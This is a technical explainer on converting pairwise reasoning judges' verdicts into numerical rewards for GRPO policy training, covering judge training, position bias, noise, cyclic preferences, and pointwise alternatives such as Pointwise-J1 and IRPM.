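# Turning pairwise reasoning judges into rewards for policy optimization

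## What a pairwise judge outputs and what policy training needs

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers shape a language model after it has learned to predict text. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to a prompt. Some procedure gives each response a number, called the reward, and training then updates the model's weights to make highly rewarded responses more likely. A short program can compute the reward for a math problem with a known answer, but no program can check whether a condolence letter strikes the right tone, so developers use a second language model as a judge for tasks like that.

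Many judge models now reason in writing before they decide. Most of these are pairwise judges, which read two responses and end with a verdict on which is better. Policy optimization cannot use a verdict directly, because it needs a numerical reward for each response. A conversion is any procedure that turns a judge's outputs into these rewards. Several exist, and they can produce quite different rewards from the same verdicts.

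### How a judge learns from known preferences

A training example for a pairwise judge consists of a prompt $x$, two responses $y_A$ and $y_B$, and a label $c^\star$ that records which response is better. The judge reads the prompt and the responses but not the label. It writes out its reasoning and ends with a verdict $c$, which the training code compares with the label:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c = c^\star \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

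In one approach to training judges, the judge produces several judgments of the same pair, and the update makes those with a correct verdict more likely, along with whatever reasoning led to them. Nobody has to write example reasoning for the judge to copy. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the dominant approach.

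Human annotators supply some of the labels. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), which trained judges on about 420,000 pairs, also used GPT-4o to label pairs, and built others by matching a correct response with an incorrect one on questions with checkable answers. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used no human preference labels. For 5,000 mathematics problems, it took wrong solutions as the worse responses. For 17,000 ordinary user requests, it had a model distort the request and answer the distorted version, so that the answer fits the original request badly. *JURIST* (2026), a judge for computer code, gets its labels by running each candidate program against tests. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) extends the method to matters of taste by applying the same 0/1 reward to a judge that predicts which of two research ideas has the higher potential impact.

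This reward depends only on the verdict, so a judge can earn full reward for a correct verdict that its reasoning does not support. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) documents such mismatches in current judges. Hong and colleagues object that a single number gives equal credit to every word of the judgment, including the words where the judge chose its criteria. When they trained on annotators' written reasons instead, accuracy rose by 2 to 9 percentage points on subjective categories.

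For anyone who wants rewards from such a judge, the more important omission is that training doesn't teach it to express how much better one response is. A correct verdict receives a reward of 1 whether the better response is slightly better or much better.

### Why two responses

The main reason is that public preference datasets consist almost entirely of pairs, as Hu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *CE-RM*, and so do many of the benchmarks on which researchers compare judges. Developers can generate pairs automatically and in bulk, whereas trustworthy scores for single responses require careful human annotation.

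A judge could read a whole group of responses at once and rank them. *Reward Reasoning Model* restricts the input to exactly two responses to leave room in the output for reasoning, and *JURIST* gives the same reason. *Reward Reasoning Model* also forbids ties. Hong and colleagues list alternatives in which the judge may declare a tie, call the case unclear or grade the strength of its preference, but judges usually just pick one of the two responses.

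### Policy optimization with GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a common algorithm for the policy's side of the process. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains an extra model to predict how much reward to expect, and then reinforces responses that beat the prediction. GRPO drops the extra model. The policy samples a group of $m$ responses to the same prompt, and the average reward of the group serves as the expectation. Each response gets an advantage:

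$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} r_k, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(r_k-\mu)^2}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\mu$ the group mean and $\sigma$ the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The update maximizes the following objective, averaged over prompts:

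$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of the response under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that sampled it. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio more than $\epsilon$ from 1 in the direction the advantage favors. The last term penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model. The judge affects this formula only through the rewards used to compute $A_i$.

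Suppose the policy writes four responses, A, B, C and D. A pointwise judge, which scores each response on its own, gives them 8, 7, 7 and 3. The mean is 6.25. The squared deviations add up to 14.75, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{14.75/4} \approx 1.92$.

| Response | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1.75 | 0.91 |
| B | 7 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| C | 7 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
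| D | 3 | −3.25 | −1.69 |

The largest effect of this step is to push the policy away from D. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by $m-1$ instead of $m$ would give advantages of 0.79, 0.34, 0.34 and −1.47. Most code also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all responses in a group have the same reward. Every advantage in such a group is zero, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

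### What GRPO ignores

Adding a constant to every reward in a group changes nothing, and neither does multiplying them all by a positive number. Replace each $r_i$ by $b r_i + d$ with $b > 0$. The mean becomes $b\mu + d$, so each deviation from the mean becomes $b(r_i - \mu)$, and the standard deviation becomes $b\sigma$. The new advantage is

$$\frac{b(r_i-\mu)}{b\sigma} = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma} = A_i$$

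Scores of 85, 75, 75 and 35 would therefore train the policy exactly as 8, 7, 7 and 3 do. A judge that scores every response too high by the same amount does no harm, but one that overscores only long responses does, because it raises some scores in the group relative to others.

The same algebra applies to the judge's own training, where the group consists of several judgments of one pair. *Reward Reasoning Model* gives correct verdicts +1 and wrong ones −1, while Whitehouse and colleagues use 1 and 0. The first scale is twice the second minus one, so the two are equivalent in standard GRPO. Whitehouse and colleagues also tested negative rewards for wrong verdicts and found them marginally worse overall. Accuracy rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on one benchmark and fell from 48.3% to 42.0% on another with only 205 pairs. Unless their code gave malformed outputs a third value, these differences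 are probably noise between training runs.

The scale of the judge's reward can still matter in two cases. Some variants of GRPO subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, so adding a constant to all rewards leaves the advantages unchanged, but doubling the rewards doubles the advantages. Scale also matters when a developer adds a second reward, such as one for correct formatting, because the normalization applies to the total reward.

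Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the absolute size of the gaps between scores in a group and keeps only their relative sizes. Scores of 7, 7, 7 and 6.9 give the same advantages as scores of 7, 7, 7 and 0, namely 0.58 for each of the first three responses and −1.73 for the fourth.

### Keeping the order and the gaps

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, say a reward should have two properties. It should preserve order, so that the better of two responses to the same prompt always has the higher reward. It should also have what they call margin awareness, meaning that $r_i - r_j$ is proportional to the true difference in quality between responses $i$ and $j$. They argue for margin awareness by reading the cancellation above in the other direction. If the reward is the true quality multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant, then the advantages are exactly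 those that the true quality would have given.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that a reward only has to rank responses correctly, so any transformation that keeps the order will do. This is true for picking the best response out of a set, but not for GRPO. If responses A, B, C and D score 8, 4, 4 and 3 instead of 8, 7, 7 and 3, their order is the same, but the mean falls to 4.75 and the advantages become 1.69, −0.39, −0.39 and −0.91. Training now makes B and C less likely, whereas the first set of scores reinforced them.

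So the gaps matter, but it is harder to say how much harm an error in them does. The derivation by Wang and colleagues shows that a perfectly proportional reward is ideal, but not how much worse an imperfect one is. Nobody can observe true quality either, so in practice people judge the gaps by how well the trained policy performs.

### The scalar reward model

The older kind of reward has no such conversion problem. A scalar reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a response, without any written reasoning. It too usually learns from pairs. The link between pairs and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests, which gives the chance that response $i$ beats response $j$ as

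$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win. A response that leads by 1 has a 73% chance of winning, and one that leads by 2 has an 88% chance. Training minimizes $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$, which pushes the scores of responses people chose above the scores of those they rejected. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. These scores suit GRPO because it subtracts the group mean, which removes any such constant.

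After training, a developer runs the model once on each of the $m$ responses and gets $m$ numbers, which always form a consistent order. The gaps between them also have a definite meaning, though not quite the one Wang and colleagues ask for. Sun and colleagues state the underlying assumption that each response has a fixed quality, each annotator adds a personal bias, and the differences between those biases follow a logistic distribution. Under this assumption, a wide gap means that annotators agree on which response is better. If nearly all of them agree that one response is slightly better, the model will assign a wide gap to a small improvement.

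Giving up this convenience can improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained a scalar reward model and a reasoning judge from the same 3-billion-parameter model on the same preference data, and the judge was clearly better at picking the better of two responses. *Reward Reasoning Model* isolates the effect of reasoning by comparing its judges with versions that had the same data but answered immediately. At 32 billion parameters, reasoning raised accuracy from 90.9% to 98.3% on the reasoning questions of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, but lowered it from 85.1% to 81.1% on the benchmark's difficult chat questions. The case for reasoning judges is thus strongest when judging a response requires working something out.

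### Four responses and six verdicts

Suppose a pairwise judge compares the same four responses. It returns one verdict for each of the six pairs: A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and A, B and C each beat D.

The advantage formula requires $r_A$, $r_B$, $r_C$ and $r_D$, but each of the six verdicts only compares two responses and gives no reward for either. No set of rewards agrees with all six verdicts, because the first three form a cycle that would require $r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A$. Real judges do produce such cycles. Dropping the verdict that C beats A leaves the order A, B, C, D, but infinitely many sets of rewards fit that order, and they lead to different advantages. The six verdicts establish only that D ranks last, not how far its reward should be below the others.

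Before a pairwise judge writes "A" or "B" as its verdict, it assigns each a probability. Wang and colleagues found that this probability is a poor reward for judges that reason first. The reasoning has usually settled the verdict before the judge gives it, so the probability collapses toward 0 or 1. The probability also depends on which other response is in the pair.

The conversions in use take five main forms:

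- Pointwise scoring: train the judge to read one response and write a score.
- Reference answers: compare each response with one or more anchors, which are fixed reference responses, and count its wins.
- Round robin: compare every response in the group with every other and use the share of comparisons each one wins.
- Knockout: drop the loser of each comparison and reward responses by how far they get.
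- Elo or Bradley–Terry ratings: run some of the possible comparisons and estimate a strength for each response from the results.

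## Testing the judge for order effects, noise and cycles

Four of the five conversions compute rewards from the judge's verdicts on pairs of responses, so they pass the judge's mistakes on to the policy. Three checks can expose many of these mistakes before training starts: swapping the two responses, repeating the same query, and looking for cycles. None needs human labels, because each only compares the judge's verdicts with one another. However, a judge that always picks the longer response passes all three.

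The test pairs should come from the policy itself, because a test on answers from different models would make a judge look more consistent than it will be in training. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested judges on two sets of answers to 650 questions. In the easy set, six models of very different strength each wrote one answer per question. In the hard set, a single model wrote all six, as in a GRPO group. Judges were roughly three times as inconsistent on the hard set. Even the best judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed to keep a stable preference in nearly a quarter of the hard cases.

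### Swapping the two responses

A test for order effects queries the judge twice on each of several hundred pairs, once with A first and once with B first, and counts the pairs whose winner changes. With 500 pairs, if the true rate is 20%, the measured rate will usually fall within 3.5 percentage points of it. Feng and colleagues ran this test on 1,120 pairs with three small models. The verdict changed on 25% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 76% for Llama3-8B.

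Interpreting such a rate requires knowing how often noise alone could change the winner. If the order has no effect and the judge picks A with probability $p$ each time, two verdicts disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 50%. If the content has no effect and the judge picks whichever response comes first with probability $q$, swapping the order changes the winner with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, which is at least 50%. A rate above 50% therefore shows position bias, while a lower rate could come from noise or position bias.

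*Who Judges Matters* (2026) applies this reasoning to a panel of three judges. It estimates that the Gemma judge followed the first position in about 88% of its choices. The Llama and Qwen judges changed fewer than half of their verdicts when the order was swapped, so swapping alone could not show what was wrong with them. The judges that Feng and colleagues tested could also declare ties, which means noise can explain changes in up to two thirds of verdicts, but Llama3-8B changed its verdict more often than that.

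A swap rate below the limit still needs to be compared with how often verdicts change when the same prompt is repeated. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) counts a judge as position-biased only if swapping changes more verdicts than repetition does, and the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies above 5 percentage points.

A change in accuracy can't replace this count, because verdicts that become wrong offset verdicts that become right. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) found that swapping the answers lowered the accuracy of Gemini-2.5-Flash by only 2 points and raised that of GPT-4o by half a point, but many more verdicts may have changed than these figures suggest.

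A verdict that changes when the two responses are swapped is very weak evidence of which one is better. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with the reference label on 60–69% of the pairs where their verdict stayed the same, but on only 47–51% of the pairs where it changed. The second range is no better than guessing, so treating those pairs as ties discards almost no useful information. The same study trained a linear classifier on the judge's internal activations just before its first verdict. The classifier predicted changes better than the other information available from that first query, so a developer could run the second query only on pairs where the classifier predicts a change.

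### Repeating the same query

One can measure a judge's noise by sending the same prompt in the same order perhaps ten times per pair and recording the share of verdicts that go against the majority. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran 50 trials on each of 29 pairs of strong answers, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini as judges, but shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so position bias may account for some of the disagreement. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority. The medians for the two judges were only 4% and 6%, but about 28% of pairs exceeded 20%. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from the model's output, reduced the disagreement but did not eliminate it.

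This figure is not directly comparable with the swap rate. If 14% of verdicts go against the majority, two separate verdicts disagree with probability $2 \times 0.86 \times 0.14 \approx 24\%$. A swap rate of 24% from such a judge is therefore no evidence of position bias, since noise alone would produce it.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found a roughly 40-fold spread in stability between judges when they were sent identical queries repeatedly, and verdicts on near-ties changed most. It is worrying if a judge's repeated verdicts split almost evenly on a large share of pairs, because a nearly random verdict counts as much in the reward as a consistent one.

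### Counting cyclic triples

For a sample of groups, have the judge compare every pair of responses, with the order chosen at random, and count the sets of three responses whose verdicts form a cycle. There is a shortcut. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one response beats the other two. A response with $w_i$ wins plays that role in $w_i(w_i-1)/2$ triples, so in a group of $m$ responses

$$\text{cyclic triples} = \frac{m(m-1)(m-2)}{6} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{w_i(w_i-1)}{2}$$

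In the earlier example, A, B and C had two wins each and D had none. The formula gives $4 - 3 = 1$ cyclic triple.

The benchmark for this count is a judge that flips coins. Its three verdicts on a triple have eight equally likely outcomes, two of which are cycles, one in each direction, so 1 triple in 4 is cyclic on average. A group of eight responses contains 56 triples, so it would make 14 of them cyclic on average.

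A partly reliable judge comes closer to this benchmark than one might expect. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and the judge gets each pair wrong with probability $e$, independently. A cycle appears if only the verdict on A and C is wrong, or if only that verdict is right:

$$e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e)$$

An error rate of 10% makes 9% of triples cyclic, and an error rate of 30% makes 21% cyclic. A cycle rate just under 25% can therefore come from a judge that is right 70% of the time. A cycle rate well above 25% means that something systematic is wrong.

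Randomizing the order of the two responses matters when counting cycles. If the code always puts the lower-numbered response first, a judge that always picks the first response produces a ranking with no cycles. With random order, the same judge produces cycles as often as coin flips would.

### Where cycles come from

Some cycles come from random error, and repeating the queries removes them. Others come from position bias and recur when the queries are repeated in the same order, so the judge has to compare each pair in both orders.

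Cycles can also come from a judge that applies several criteria. Suppose it weighs accuracy, clarity and completeness equally, and prefers the response that wins on two of the three:

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

A judge's verdicts can form a cycle even when each one follows correctly from the criteria. For example, response A may beat B on accuracy and completeness, B may beat C on accuracy and clarity, and C may beat A on clarity and completeness. Asking again only confirms such a cycle, so the conversion to rewards has to break it by some rule, such as Kemeny ranking, which picks the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts. One way to find these cycles is to judge each cyclic triple again many times, with each pair in both orders, and see which cycles remain.

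Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that position bias and conflicting criteria both contribute to intransitive verdicts, meaning verdicts that fit no ranking. They had GPT-4-Turbo compare three closely matched models' answers to 805 instructions. On 217 instructions, all three verdicts stayed the same when the answers were swapped, and only one of these instructions had intransitive verdicts. Of the other 588, 67 did. One case is weak evidence for conflicting criteria, and most intransitive cases clearly occur where verdicts are sensitive to order. But close pairs are probably prone to both position bias and conflicting criteria, so this split cannot fully separate the two.

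*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) also gives some reason to think that real cycles matter little. At 8 billion parameters, an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, which cannot represent cycles, scored 70.10% on a preference benchmark, while a model that can represent them scored 70.08%. At 2 billion parameters, however, a hybrid with separate ranking and cyclic parts scored 47.6% on factuality, against 45.7% for Bradley–Terry.

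Fixing the criteria in advance helps a little. Feng and colleagues had judges write their own rubric, which reduced changed verdicts by 16% and violations of a consistent ranking by 11%. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo a checklist, and intransitive cases fell from 68 to 64. *ELSPR* (2025) removes cyclic preferences from the data used to train the judge.

### Published rates

Xu and colleagues judged every pair twice in each order and averaged the four preferences. They repeated this for four sets of three models. Jahan and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts per pair. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) queried both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts differed.

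| Study | Judge | What counts as a violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Cycles and inconsistent ties | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Cycles, near-ties decided | 0.2–2.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Cycles and inconsistent ties | 20.9–22.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Cycles, near-ties decided | 0.2–2.0% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | Cycles among testable triples | 4.7% |
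| Jahan and colleagues | Llama-4 | Cycles among testable triples | 12.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini-2.5 | Cycles among testable triples | 15.3% |
| *TrustJudge* | Llama-3.1-70B | Any violation in a set of 4 or 5 responses | 15.2% |

These rates are not comparable, mainly because of how ties are treated. GPT-3.5-Turbo can look very good or very bad depending on that treatment. Position affected at least one of its verdicts on over 96% of instructions, so averaging the two orders pushed its preferences toward 0.5. Xu and colleagues treated any preference from 0.475 to 0.525 as a tie. If A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C, that counts as a violation even though it isn't a cycle.

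The cycle rate expected from coin flips also depends on which sets of responses are counted. Jahan and colleagues left out triples in which one response's two wins made the third verdict irrelevant, which raises the chance rate to at least 1 in 3. With four responses and no ties, coin flips would produce at least one cycle in 62.5% of sets, so the *TrustJudge* figure is better than it looks when compared with a rate per triple. Most of the violations in *TrustJudge* involve ties. Adding up the judge's probabilities for each outcome over both orders and choosing the most probable outcome lowered the violation rate to 4.4%. This method probably helps less with reasoning judges, whose probabilities tend to be close to 0 or 1.

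Reasoning may add cycles. When Xu and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to reason before answering, the number of instructions on which every verdict stayed the same after the answers were swapped rose from 217 to 301. But intransitive cases also rose, from 68 to 153 when near-ties counted as ties and from 23 to 47 when they didn't. Part of this increase may come from how they measured it, because if reasoning pushes each preference to 0 or 1, the average of four preferences is exactly 0.5 more often.

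All of these rates describe general-purpose models prompted to act as judges. For judges trained by reinforcement learning, the next section gives J1's figures on changed verdicts and ties, but cycle rates don't seem to have been published. Training for correct verdicts should reduce random error, but it doesn't directly reward consistency across a whole group, so developers should measure cycles themselves.

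### Do pairwise prompts magnify bias?

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that judges favor long answers and an authoritative tone more strongly when they compare two answers than when they score each alone. They argue that direct comparison draws attention to superficial differences. Having the judge analyze each answer separately before comparing them improved results on a benchmark of deliberately misleading answers and beat pointwise scoring on an ordinary benchmark.

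Yagubyan found that the two judges kept picking winners between answers whose average scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, and concludes that a forced choice can make a negligible difference look decisive. *TrustJudge* found that scores and verdicts conflicted in 23% of cases, but a conflict doesn't show whether the score or the verdict is wrong.

People who train policies reply that pointwise scores are too coarse to show real differences. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, scored the same responses repeatedly and found that the noise was about as large as the spread within a group. Dividing by a small standard deviation then amplifies the noise. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight language model, reports that pointwise scores squeezed each group into about a quarter of the reward range, and that pairwise verdicts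 worked better.

Both sides could be right, since a pairwise judge can detect finer differences and also be more easily swayed by length. Reflection still had to subtract a penalty for long answers because its judge preferred them. The choice depends on whether the extra differences the judge detects are differences in quality, which the consistency checks can't show. Testing that requires labeled pairs in which the better answer is shorter or plainer.

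### Majority voting

Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time on a given pair. Ask it five times and take the majority. If the errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$\binom{5}{3}0.7^3\,0.3^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.7^4\,0.3 + 0.7^5 = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 \approx 0.84$$

Three votes would give 78% and eleven would give 92%. Yagubyan found that eleven votes were enough, on average, to match the majority of all 50 trials 95% of the time. But that majority is only the judge's most frequent verdict, which may be wrong.

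Independence is a strong assumption, because an accuracy of 70% usually means that some pairs are easy and others hard. If the judge is right 90% of the time on half the pairs and 50% on the rest, taking the majority of five votes raises overall accuracy only to about 75%. On a pair where the judge is right 30% of the time, because it consistently prefers longer responses or the first position, the majority is right only 16% of the time.

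In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues used eight votes per pair. With 8-billion-parameter judges, the trained policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, rose from 39.4% to 41.3% with anchors and from 38.7% to 40.0% with a round robin. The round-robin gain also includes the effect of a repair for cycles. An odd number of votes would be safer, because a judge that is right 70% of the time splits 4–4 on about 14% of pairs, and their anchor procedure counts a split as a win for the policy's response.

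### Removing position bias

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. Zhang and colleagues have the judge score both responses in each order and add up the scores, so that each response gets the benefit of the first position once. If the judge gives only a verdict, a disagreement between the two orders counts as a tie. This removes the bias, but it also removes much of the signal if the judge is strongly biased, since a judge that changes its verdict on 44% of pairs leaves all of those pairs tied.

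Randomizing the order requires no extra computation and turns position bias into noise. Wang and colleagues chose this method for *RRC*. Xu and colleagues found that judging each pair in both orders gave 17–44% fewer intransitive cases than random order for GPT-4-Turbo. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, using both orders did slightly worse because so many of its preferences became ties.

Reflection used a judge that compares each response with an anchor, and kept the anchor in the same position, first or second, for the whole group of responses to a prompt. If the position adds the same bonus to every reward, it raises the group mean by the same amount, so subtracting the mean removes the bias. A fixed order also needs only one call per comparison.

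But this requires that every reward can rise by the full bonus. Reflection's judge gives one of five levels, which map onto a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the levels are evenly spaced and the first position raises each verdict by one level where possible:

| Response | Fair reward | Advantage | Reward with bonus | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.34 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
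| C | 0.50 | −0.45 | 0.75 | −0.30 |
| D | 0.25 | −1.34 | 0.50 | −1.51 |

A is already at the top of the scale, so the bonus raises only B's score. The two scores become equal, and training no longer favors the better response. The problem is worse with binary verdicts, because every reward is at one end of the scale and the bonus can only turn narrow losses into wins. If it makes every response beat the anchor, all advantages are zero.

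A fixed order also requires an anchor. When the responses in a group are compared with each other, one response in each pair has to come first, so they can't all keep the same position. The closest equivalent is a schedule in which each response comes first equally often. In a round robin, this is possible only if the group has an odd number of responses.

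## Training the judge to score one response at a time

The most direct conversion is to train a pointwise judge, which outputs a score that GRPO can use as the reward. Scoring a group of $m$ responses takes $m$ judge calls. Numerical scores can't produce cyclic preferences, and each prompt contains only one response, so there is no position bias.

A judge that scores one response at a time is hard to train because preference data consists mostly of pairs without scores. Pointwise-J1 and IRPM solve this by having the judge score the two responses in a pair separately, then checking the scores against the preference label.

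### Pointwise-J1

Whitehouse and colleagues trained a pointwise version of J1 on the same 22,000 pairs as the pairwise version. Each training step works as follows:

1. The code splits a preference pair into two prompts, each containing the user's request and one of the responses.
2. The judge answers each prompt separately. Its instructions ask it to describe an ideal response, compare the actual response with it, and give a score from 0 to 10 with at most one decimal place.
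3. The code compares the two scores. Both judgments earn a reward of 1 if the preferred response scored higher, and 0 otherwise.
4. GRPO makes the rewarded judgments more likely.

If $s_c$ is the score of the chosen response and $s_r$ that of the rejected one, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_c > s_r \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The judge samples five judgments per prompt. Suppose the code matches the five judgments of the chosen response with the five of the rejected response in order:

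| Match | Chosen response | Rejected response | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 4 | 1 |

For the chosen response, the rewarded judgments get an advantage of 0.82 and the other two get −1.22. But a judgment's reward depends partly on which score it happens to be paired with. The 7 in the second match got no reward because it was paired with another 7, and it would have got a reward of 1 against the 4 in the last match. IRPM reduces this noise by comparing each score with all the scores of the other response.

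### Scores from a pairwise judge

Whitehouse and colleagues also tried having a pairwise judge write scores. In one variant, the judge scores both responses, and the higher score determines the verdict. In another, it writes two scores and a verdict, and the reward depends only on the verdict. At 8 billion parameters, the ordinary verdict-only judge averaged 61.8% over five benchmarks, compared with 61.3% for the judge that wrote only scores and 59.7% for the one that wrote both.

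These scores don't solve the conversion problem, because they depend on the other response in the prompt. The same answer might get an 8 next to a weak alternative and a 6 next to a strong one.

J1-Qwen-32B-MultiTask, the best of the original J1 models, learned jointly to score two responses side by side and to score one response alone, so a developer can use it either way.

### Is a pointwise judge more accurate?

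Whitehouse and colleagues compared pairwise and pointwise judges on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of 12,700 pairs in which one response is verifiably correct. They counted a pairwise judge as right only if it picked the correct response in both orders, and a pointwise judge as right only if it gave the correct response a strictly higher score. By this strict measure, the pointwise judge was more accurate at both model sizes they tested.

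The last column below gives half credit for each tie. For the pairwise judges, it shows accuracy averaged over the two response orders, so a verdict that flips with the order also gets half credit.

| Judge | Form | Strict accuracy | Flips or ties | Accuracy with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Llama-70B | Pairwise | 61.2% | 21.9% | 72.6% |
| J1-Llama-70B | Pointwise | 65.0% | 13.7% | 71.9% |
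| J1-Qwen-32B | Pairwise | 65.2% | 14.5% | 74.4% |
| J1-Qwen-32B | Pointwise | 69.3% | 13.0% | 75.8% |
| J1-Qwen-32B-MultiTask | Pairwise | 67.0% | 17.0% | 76.5% |
| J1-Qwen-32B-MultiTask | Pointwise | 70.6% | 10.5% | 75.9% |

The pointwise form leads by about four points under strict scoring, but that lead mostly disappears with half credit. The pointwise form is then slightly behind in two cases and 1.4 points ahead in the third.

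Giving half credit for ties and order-dependent verdicts is the better measure for someone who needs rewards. Tied responses get the same reward, so training favors neither. If the verdict depends on the order of the responses and the code randomizes that order, the judge picks each response half the time, so the effects cancel on average. Both cases are less harmful than consistently preferring the worse response, but the strict measure counts all three as failures. At 70 billion parameters, the pointwise judge scored the worse response higher on 21.3% of pairs, while the pairwise judge picked the worse response in both orders on at most 16.9%.

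The pairwise figures are slightly uncertain. Average accuracy over the two orders should equal strict accuracy plus half the flip rate. For J1-Qwen-32B that gives 72.5%, but the reported figure is 74.4%. Judgments that ended without a valid verdict could explain the difference. The discrepancy is at most one point for the other two judges, but that is enough to reverse the order of the two MultiTask results. The data therefore don't show that either form is generally more accurate.

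Training on both tasks improved the pairwise form by about two points but barely changed the pointwise form's accuracy when ties get half credit. The pointwise form's strict accuracy did rise, from 69.3% to 70.6%, because it produced fewer ties. Ties fell by 2.5 points, while correct orderings rose by 1.3 points and wrong ones by 1.2, so the additional training broke ties at about chance accuracy.

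Developers who keep a pairwise judge can also reduce its flips. Whitehouse and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge, rewarding it only when it was right in both orders. Compared with ordinary training on both orders, this cut flips from 36.8% to 28.7% on PPE Correctness and from 27.7% to 26.0% on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs. But average accuracy over the two orders fell by about half a point on PPE Correctness.

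### IRPM: comparing groups of scores

*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same idea as Pointwise-J1 but uses the sampled scores more efficiently. For each preference pair, the judge writes $G$ critiques and scores of the chosen response and another $G$ of the rejected one. Each judgment's reward depends on how its score compares with all the scores of the other response. In the main experiments, $G$ is 4.

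The mathematics extends the Bradley–Terry model, which applies the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ to the difference between two fixed scores. A reasoning judge may give a different score each time, so Song and colleagues define the probability as an average over random scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(s^c - s^r)\big]$$

Here $s^c$ and $s^r$ are independent scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Nobody can compute this average exactly, but the sampled scores give a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning an estimate from random samples:

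$$\hat P(y_c \succ y_r) = \frac{1}{G^2}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\sigma(s_i^c - s_j^r)$$

With four scores on each side, this formula uses 16 comparisons from eight judgments. It also splits into one reward per judgment. The reward for the $i$-th judgment of the chosen response is the average of $\sigma(s_i^c - s_j^r)$ over all the rejected response's scores. The reward for the $j$-th judgment of the rejected response is the average of the same quantity over all the chosen response's scores, so a lower score gets a higher reward.

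Song and colleagues tested this reward and four alternatives:

- IRPM-Preference uses the probabilities above as rewards.
- IRPM-AUC replaces the logistic function with a yes-or-no comparison. A judgment's reward is the share of scores on the other side that it orders correctly.
- IRPM-Mean gives +1 to a judgment of the chosen response if its score is above the mean rejected score, and −1 otherwise. For the rejected response, the score has to be below the mean chosen score.
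- IRPM-Median uses the median of the other side instead of the mean.
- IRPM-Interval uses the cautious end of a 95% confidence interval around the mean, so a score has to clear a higher bar when the other side's scores vary widely.

The last three can also require a minimum margin $\delta$. In every variant, an output in the wrong format loses 0.5. The code computes GRPO advantages separately for the two responses because they belong to different prompts.

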